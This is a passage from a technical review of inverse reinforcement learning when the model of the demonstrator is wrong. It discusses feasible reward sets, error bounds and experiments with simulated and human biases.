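The bound also does not cover language models, the main application in *Beyond Imitation*. The paper proves that the usual way of training a model to copy demonstrations is equivalent to a form of IRL, but only without a strongly convex penalty, so $\mu$ is zero and the bound is infinite. The method computes a reward for each token by subtracting a half-trained copy's log-probability from the trained model's. Across four models and three sets of prompts, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the answers produced after further training on this reward to the original model's 55 to 67 per cent of the time. The reward is evidently useful for training, but the win rate doesn't measure how closely it matches the reward of the people who wrote the demonstrations.

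### Keeping every compatible reward

Instead of choosing one reward, a learner can keep the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour, known as the feasible set. Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues analysed such sets in 2021 and 2023. For an optimal demonstrator, the set consists of all rewards of the form

$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-\zeta(s,a),$$

where $V$ is again a free choice of values, and $\zeta(s,a)\ge0$ is the amount by which an action falls short of the best one. It must be zero for every action that the demonstrator takes.

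This form makes it easy to see how an error in the assumed dynamics spreads. Take any reward in the true set, keep its $V$ and $\zeta$, and replace the true transition probabilities with the learner's. The new reward belongs to the learner's set, and no entry has changed by more than

$$\gamma\,\Delta_P\,\max_s|V(s)|,$$

where $\Delta_P$ is the largest summed error in the probabilities for one state and action. The same works in reverse, so if the values have a limit, the two sets are close together whenever the dynamics are nearly right. Skalse and Abate's theorem about wrong dynamics still holds, because it concerns the single reward that a learner picks. The true reward has a close neighbour in the learner's set, but he does not know which one it is.

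However, the set is very sensitive to mistakes by the demonstrator. If a customer orders coffee 99 times and tea once, her choices are optimal only under rewards that make both drinks equally good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) solves this by setting a limit $\epsilon$ for each demonstrator on how much she may lose per step compared with the best policy. It keeps every reward under which all demonstrators stay within their limits. To give $\epsilon$ a fixed scale, it considers only non-negative rewards that add up to 1.

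Suppose the customer's true reward is 1 for coffee and 0 for tea. Her actual shortfall is then 0.01, and the learner obtains these sets:

| Declared shortfall $\epsilon$ | Rewards for coffee in the set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 only |
| 0.005 | 0.497 to 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.449 to 1 |

If the learner overstates the demonstrator's shortfall, the set of rewards grows gradually, but if the learner understates it, the set excludes the true reward. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that the declared limits exclude none of the rewards they hope to recover. In effect, this assumption replaces the demonstrator model. It limits how much reward people lose through mistakes without describing how they make them, but that loss depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't yet know. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the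 results.

They measure the error of a set by the most that the truly optimal policy would lose under any reward in it. Let $d_k$ be the frequencies of demonstrator $k$'s actions, and $d^*$ those of the optimal policy. Their Theorem 3.6 bounds the error by

$$\min\big(\|d-d^*\|_1+\epsilon\big),$$

where the minimum runs over all weighted averages $(d,\epsilon)$ of the pairs $(d_k,\epsilon_k)$. For the customer with $\epsilon=0.01$ the bound is 0.03, and the actual error is 0.01.

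Theorem 3.7 requires enough demonstrators to rule out every bad reward, meaning one under which the optimal policy would lose more than $\delta$. No demonstrator has to be nearly optimal. For each bad reward, some demonstrator's declared limit must be within $\delta$ of her real shortfall under some correct reward, and moving from that correct reward to the bad one must increase the optimal policy's return by more than hers. Her shortfall under the bad reward would then exceed her limit, which removes that reward from the set. Once every bad reward is removed, the total error is at most $\delta$. The declared limits must therefore be nearly exact as well as high enough.

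Neither theorem guarantees that the learner infers what the demonstrators want. A reward that makes all policies equally good always belongs to the set and has zero error by this measure, although its STARC distance from any reward that ranks some policies above others is 0.5. Kim and colleagues deal with this by selecting the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy, such as random choice. For the customer with $\epsilon=0.01$, this selects the correct reward of 1 for coffee.

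They also prove that two common alternatives can fail where their own method succeeds. One is maximum-entropy IRL with a fixed inverse temperature for each demonstrator, and the other fits a reward to rankings of the demonstrators. For each there is a constant $C>0$ such that, even on data for which Theorem 3.6 promises an arbitrarily small error, every reward it returns has an error of at least $C$. This is a worst case on specially constructed data, but the experiments point the same way. In a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 hidden shortcuts, each demonstrator knew a single shortcut and otherwise took the ordinary way. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error of the feasible-set method fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The error of maximum-entropy IRL hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. (The ranking method did worse than both in this setting, so they left it out.)

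The maximum-entropy learner's model is misspecified here because it treats a failure to use a shortcut as random noise around good behaviour, when the failure comes from consistent ignorance. Adding demonstrators with the same kind of ignorance does not correct the mistake. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. A language model trained with the feasible-set method ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum-entropy IRL. A constant reward would have achieved 50 per cent.

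### A demonstrator who fits a nearby reward

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses the environments in which to watch the demonstrator, and wants a reward that will also work elsewhere. An appendix assumes that in all these environments she follows exactly the policy that the maximal causal entropy model predicts for some parameters $\tilde\theta$ close to the true $\theta^*$. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ be the most that she loses by this, in any of the environments, under her true reward. With high probability, once the learner has enough data, the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward loses at most a constant times

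$$\text{estimation error}+\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}.$$

The estimation error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, but $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ stays the same. The proof is short because the demonstrations are correct evidence about $\tilde\theta$, so every result for a correct model applies to it. Moving from $\tilde\theta$ to $\theta^*$ then adds a term proportional to the demonstrator's own loss. In an environment outside the training set, the loss has a further term for aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal.

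When the learner assumes the wrong inverse temperature, the lost value grows with the square of the error. Suppose coffee is worth 2 more than tea, and the learner assumes an inverse temperature of 1. Counting the entropy bonus, a customer loses 0.0019 per order if her inverse temperature is really 1.1, and 0.0068 if it is 1.2.

By Cao and colleagues' theorem, some reward explains the behaviour in a single environment whenever every action has a positive probability. The restrictions are that the reward must be close to the true one, linear in the known features, and the same in every environment.

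The appendix requires $\tilde\theta$ to lie within $1/R$ of $\theta^*$, with

$$R=\eta B_\phi H(H+1),$$

where $\eta$ is the inverse temperature, $B_\phi$ the largest length of a feature vector and $H$ the number of steps. Within this distance the curvature of the loss changes by at most a factor of $e$, which the proof needs. The paper's experiments use $\eta=20$, $B_\phi=1$ and $H=100$, so the permitted distance is 1/202,000, for parameter vectors with a length of up to 1. At the maximum length, and if the environments reveal the whole vector, the true inverse temperature may be lower than the assumed 20 by just under 0.0001. It may not be higher at all, because a higher inverse temperature is equivalent to a longer parameter vector, and $\tilde\theta$ has the same maximum length. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the inference may well tolerate larger errors, but the proof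 doesn't cover them.

The paper excludes deterministic experts because the reward is identifiable only with the entropy bonus. A learner can approximate such experts with a large $\eta$, but $R$ grows with $\eta$, so the permitted distance shrinks to zero as the demonstrator becomes deterministic.

Requiring one reward to explain the demonstrator's behaviour everywhere excludes many ordinary biases. Suppose the commuter drives in three towns, each with one street leading on from the café. The café is always open in the first town, always shut in the second and open on half of all mornings in the third. She judges the first two correctly but believes that the third café opens on 60 per cent of mornings. With her original rewards, this error raises the value of the detour by 0.8 in the third town and does not change it in the other two. Any fixed change in her rewards would alter the value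 of the detour by an amount that is linear in the probability that the café is open. If that amount is zero when the probability is 0 and when it is 1, it cannot be 0.8 when the probability is one half, so no single reward explains how she drives in all three towns.

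## What experiments with simulated and human biases show

Skalse and Abate, and Hong and colleagues in their negative theorem, chose counterexamples that make the error in the inferred reward as large as possible. Ordinary biases such as impatience or overconfidence are not chosen this way and may cause much smaller errors. Hong and colleagues tested this in two simulated settings and on recordings of people. The reward error grew less than proportionally with the policy divergence and fell as the assumed model improved.

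### Gridworlds and a moon landing

The simplest tests use three gridworlds of 8 by 4 cells, in which 30 per cent of moves slip in a wrong direction. The learner is given the whole reward function except the value of one goal. The demonstrator either underestimates how often moves slip or discounts the future too steeply, and the learner's model of the demonstrator omits this bias.

The bounds in Corollaries 4 and 5 are too loose to be useful for biases of ordinary size, so only a simulation can show how wrong the inferred reward is.

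The second setting is Lunar Lander, a computer game in which a pilot fires engines to land a spacecraft gently. The unknown parameter is the position where the pilot wants to land. Some simulated pilots have a wrong idea of how the craft responds to its engines, and others are still learning to fly. Hong and colleagues used 10 datasets of 10,000 observations each. With that much data, little of the error is due to chance, and most comes from the model of the pilot.

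The human data came from 10 people who played the game. Nobody can write down a person's true demonstrator model, so Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the recorded play (behavioural cloning) and used this clone as the true model. They then moved the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal policy to the clone, and the reward error fell as the assumed model got closer to the clone.

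### What these designs can detect

Theorem 3, the linear error bound, allows the squared error to grow in proportion to the divergence, so slower growth is consistent with it. The results are also encouraging for anyone who models people approximately, since some natural biases cause only moderate errors. But several features of the experimental design make large errors unlikely.

Most importantly, the gridworld reward has a single unknown parameter. The counterexamples for a wrong discount rate need at least two unknown rewards, such as one for reaching the café and one for driving on, so that a change in one can hide a change in the other. They cannot arise when the learner knows everything except the value of one goal. The gridworld rewards also never exceed 3, while the counterexamples for small errors rely on very large rewards or very weak preferences.

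The learner picks the parameter from a grid of 32 or 64 candidate values. If the values are evenly spaced and the true one is among them, any error below 1.6 per cent of the range with 32 values, or 0.8 per cent with 64, rounds to zero. The experiments would therefore detect a large error caused by a small bias, but they can't show how quickly the error approaches zero as the bias does.

None of this tests the worst case in Theorem 2, because the simulated demonstrators had their biases before they produced any data.

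The human series is also limited because it ends at the correct model by construction. As the assumed model approaches the clone, the error has to disappear, apart from chance and rounding. The series therefore shows only how the error changes along one particularly favourable path. People improving a model of human psychology usually correct one bias at a time, which can make the inference worse.

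Suppose the fork offers a prize of 1 after five steps and a prize of $\theta=3$ after thirty. The demonstrator discounts at 0.97 and overrates the far prize by 30 per cent, while the learner assumes a rate of 0.98 and no overrating. The two mistakes nearly cancel, and he infers $\theta=2.95$. If he then learns her true discount rate but not that she overrates the far prize, he infers 3.90. His model is now more realistic as psychology, but its predictions at the true reward are worse. The divergence there rises from nearly zero to 0.015, which is consistent with Theorem 3. A modeller should therefore judge progress by how well the model predicts behaviour, not by how many biases it includes.

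### Treating bias as noise

An earlier study, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), had much worse results. When it inferred rewards from systematically biased demonstrations while assuming that the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, the inferred rewards were often badly wrong.

Each simulated bias alters one part of the recursion for optimal action values. One demonstrator expects chance events to go her way, and another cares about the best moment of an experience instead of the total. Three are short-sighted: one has a low discount factor, one discounts hyperbolically and one plans only a few steps ahead. The remaining biases are noisy choice, the illusion of control and a distorted perception of gains and losses. A parameter sets the strength of each bias.

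The main test used 20 random environments with 10 states and two actions. The reward had three unknown parameters with four possible values each, giving 64 candidate rewards, and the learner saw trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps. The score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the true reward's probability under the exact Bayesian posterior, so lower is better. With equal prior probabilities, a learner that ignores the data scores $\log 64\approx4.16$.

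When the learner knew the type and strength of the bias, biased demonstrators were often more informative than rational ones. With 30 steps, every type of bias except distorted gains and losses was, at its best setting, more informative than perfect rationality. A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver placed on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight, but those who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to them.

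| Steps planned ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

The prior alone scores $\log4\approx1.386$, so the most far-sighted drivers taught the learner almost nothing.

Chan and colleagues then replaced the correct model with a Boltzmann-rational one with $\beta=10$. In the random environments, the loss from this wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases. Sometimes the learner would have done better to keep its prior and ignore the behaviour. The wrong model also made inference much worse in the driving simulation.

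The high inverse temperature probably contributed. With $\beta=10$ and two available actions, the model assigns a probability of about one in 22,000 to an action whose value is 1 lower than the other's. If a biased demonstrator takes such an action once, nearly all of the true reward's posterior probability shifts to any reward under which that action is clearly better. A learner that assumed more noise would draw weaker conclusions from the same mistake. The comparison uses only one value of $\beta$, so it doesn't show how much of the damage comes from this overconfidence.

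### Small deviations and structural errors

An inference can score well on squared parameter distance but badly on log loss. The customer from the earlier example is indifferent between coffee and tea but orders coffee as if it were worth 0.1 more. If the learner's candidate values for the reward difference are spaced 0.1 apart, then after 10,000 orders the learner is almost certain that the difference is 0.1. The squared error is only 0.01, but the posterior probability of the true value, 0, is about one in 270,000, which gives a log loss of 12.5. Log loss does not depend on how close the favoured candidate is to the true value, and even a tiny bias makes it large when the record is long.

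The records in the random environments were too short for that. A calculation that Chan and colleagues do not make puts a limit on how much damage a small bias could have done there. Let $P_\theta$ be the true probability distribution over whole records when the reward is $\theta$, and let $\tilde P_\theta$ be the one that the learner assumes. Write $\bar P$ and $\bar Q$ for the averages of $P_\theta$ and $\tilde P_\theta$ over the prior. The log loss under the wrong model exceeds the log loss under the right one by exactly

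$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[D_{KL}(P_\theta\,\|\,\tilde P_\theta)\big]-D_{KL}(\bar P\,\|\,\bar Q).$$

The second divergence is never negative, so the extra loss is at most the first divergence. If the learner has the dynamics right, the first divergence is the policy divergence summed over the steps of the record. A bias with a divergence of 0.01 per step can therefore add at most 0.3 to the log loss over 30 steps, which is small compared with 4.16. The large losses that Chan and colleagues found must come from models that predicted the demonstrators' behaviour very badly.

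The fork shows how small and large errors of this kind are related. In the table below, the learner always assumes a discount rate of 0.98 and $\beta=1$, and the true value of the far prize is always 3. Only the demonstrator changes. The last demonstrator also discounts at 0.98 but ignores everything more than 20 steps away.

| Demonstrator | Takes the far road | Divergence | Inferred value | Squared error |
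|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate 0.98 | 67.5% | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Discount rate 0.97 | 58.5% | 0.018 | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Discount rate 0.95 | 46.8% | 0.091 | 1.42 | 2.5 |
| Looks 20 steps ahead | 28.8% | 0.31 | 0 | 9 |

The squared error is between 27 and 29 times the divergence in every row where the model is wrong. In this example, then, the squared error is roughly proportional to the divergence whether the learner slightly misjudges the discount rate or completely misunderstands how she plans. If his candidates ran only from 1 to 4, he would infer 1 in the last row and the squared error would be 4. The error would then grow less than proportionally because his estimate had reached the edge of the permitted range. A limited range of candidates may also explain part of the pattern Hong and colleagues observed.

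The last row nonetheless differs in kind from the others. The demonstrator takes the far road equally often whether the prize there is worth 3 or 300, so her behaviour contains no information about the prize's value. The learner treats it as informative and becomes increasingly certain that the prize is worthless. Chan and colleagues describe the same mistake in a five-by-five icy grid with two prizes. A short-sighted demonstrator walks to the nearer prize because she cannot see the other. A learner who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearer prize is not worth much less than the distant one.

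This may also explain their more encouraging finding, that a roughly correct model is often enough. In many cases, a learner who knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. At the fork, a learner who thinks the demonstrator looks 25 steps ahead, when she looks only 20, misjudges the strength of her bias. But he still knows that she cannot see a prize 30 steps away, so he correctly infers nothing about its value from her choice.

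Even mistaking one type of short-sightedness for another did less harm than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Suppose the demonstrator at the fork looks 20 steps ahead, but the learner believes that she discounts at 0.90. He still finds a worthless prize more plausible than one worth 3, but each choice adds an average of only 0.011 to the log-likelihood ratio favouring the worthless prize, compared with 0.31 for the learner who assumes 0.98. His mistaken model predicts that distant prizes barely affect her, so he infers little about the prize from her choices.

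The learner with the right model knew the bias exactly, so its advantage over the learner with the Boltzmann model is an upper limit on what better modelling can gain. Chan and colleagues point out that when Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data in 2019, they found only a very limited benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality. Shah and colleagues attributed this to their neural-network planner being more brittle than exact planning.

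A large error in the reward parameters doesn't always lead to equally bad behaviour. In a second driving test, Chan and colleagues used maximum likelihood to infer the rewards of drivers whose planning horizon the learner knew. When that horizon was seven steps, the cosine similarity between the inferred and true parameters was 0.350, an angle of about 70 degrees. A car that optimised the inferred reward still got a return of 0.856, on a scale where driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0 and the best trajectory scores 1. The search for the reward parameters started from their true values, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

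### Experiments since 2025

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the size of the error in the demonstrator model and measure the resulting error in the inferred reward. The measurements by Hong and colleagues are still the most direct evidence, but they are several years old, and nobody seems to have repeated them with more than one unknown parameter.

Most recent work has addressed other questions. The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the relation between behaviour and reward from examples instead of assuming it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a demonstrator who is still learning, like some of the simulated pilots in Lunar Lander, and uses a model that allows her policy to change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains a theorem about slightly misspecified experts, but all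 its experiments keep the inverse temperature at the assumed value of 20.

The closest thing to a new measurement comes from Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026). Their method, *MAVRL*, infers one reward from up to four kinds of simulated feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between trajectories, ratings and emergency stops. In one test, they made the feedback noisier or miscalibrated it, without giving the learner any information about the change. They then trained a policy on the inferred reward and scored its true return on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and a nearly optimal one gets 100.

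In a gridworld with sparse rewards, the return of a learner that used only demonstrations fell from 95.0 to 9.9 when the demonstrator was noisier than the learner assumed. When the learner used demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together, corrupting the comparisons, ratings or stops lowered the return by at most a tenth, both in this gridworld and in another with a cliff. Corrupting the demonstrations lowered it from 100 to 50.0 with sparse rewards and to 38.1 with the cliff. These are averages over 10 runs, with standard errors of 10 to 17 points.

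The result that a wrong inverse temperature only rescales the inferred reward assumes that the learner sees the demonstrator's whole policy. In these gridworlds the learner saw a single demonstration, so the drop doesn't contradict that result. Baur and colleagues also made the data worse, because they changed the demonstrator's noise and not the learner's assumption about it. Even a learner that knew about the extra noise might have learned little from one poor demonstration. The comparison includes no such learner, so it can't separate the effect of a wrong model from the effect of bad data.

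The return is also a poor measure of the error in the inferred reward. In the gridworld with the cliff, a correct model and all four kinds of feedback produced a policy with a perfect score of 100, although the EPIC distance between the inferred and true rewards was 0.481 on a scale from 0 to 1.
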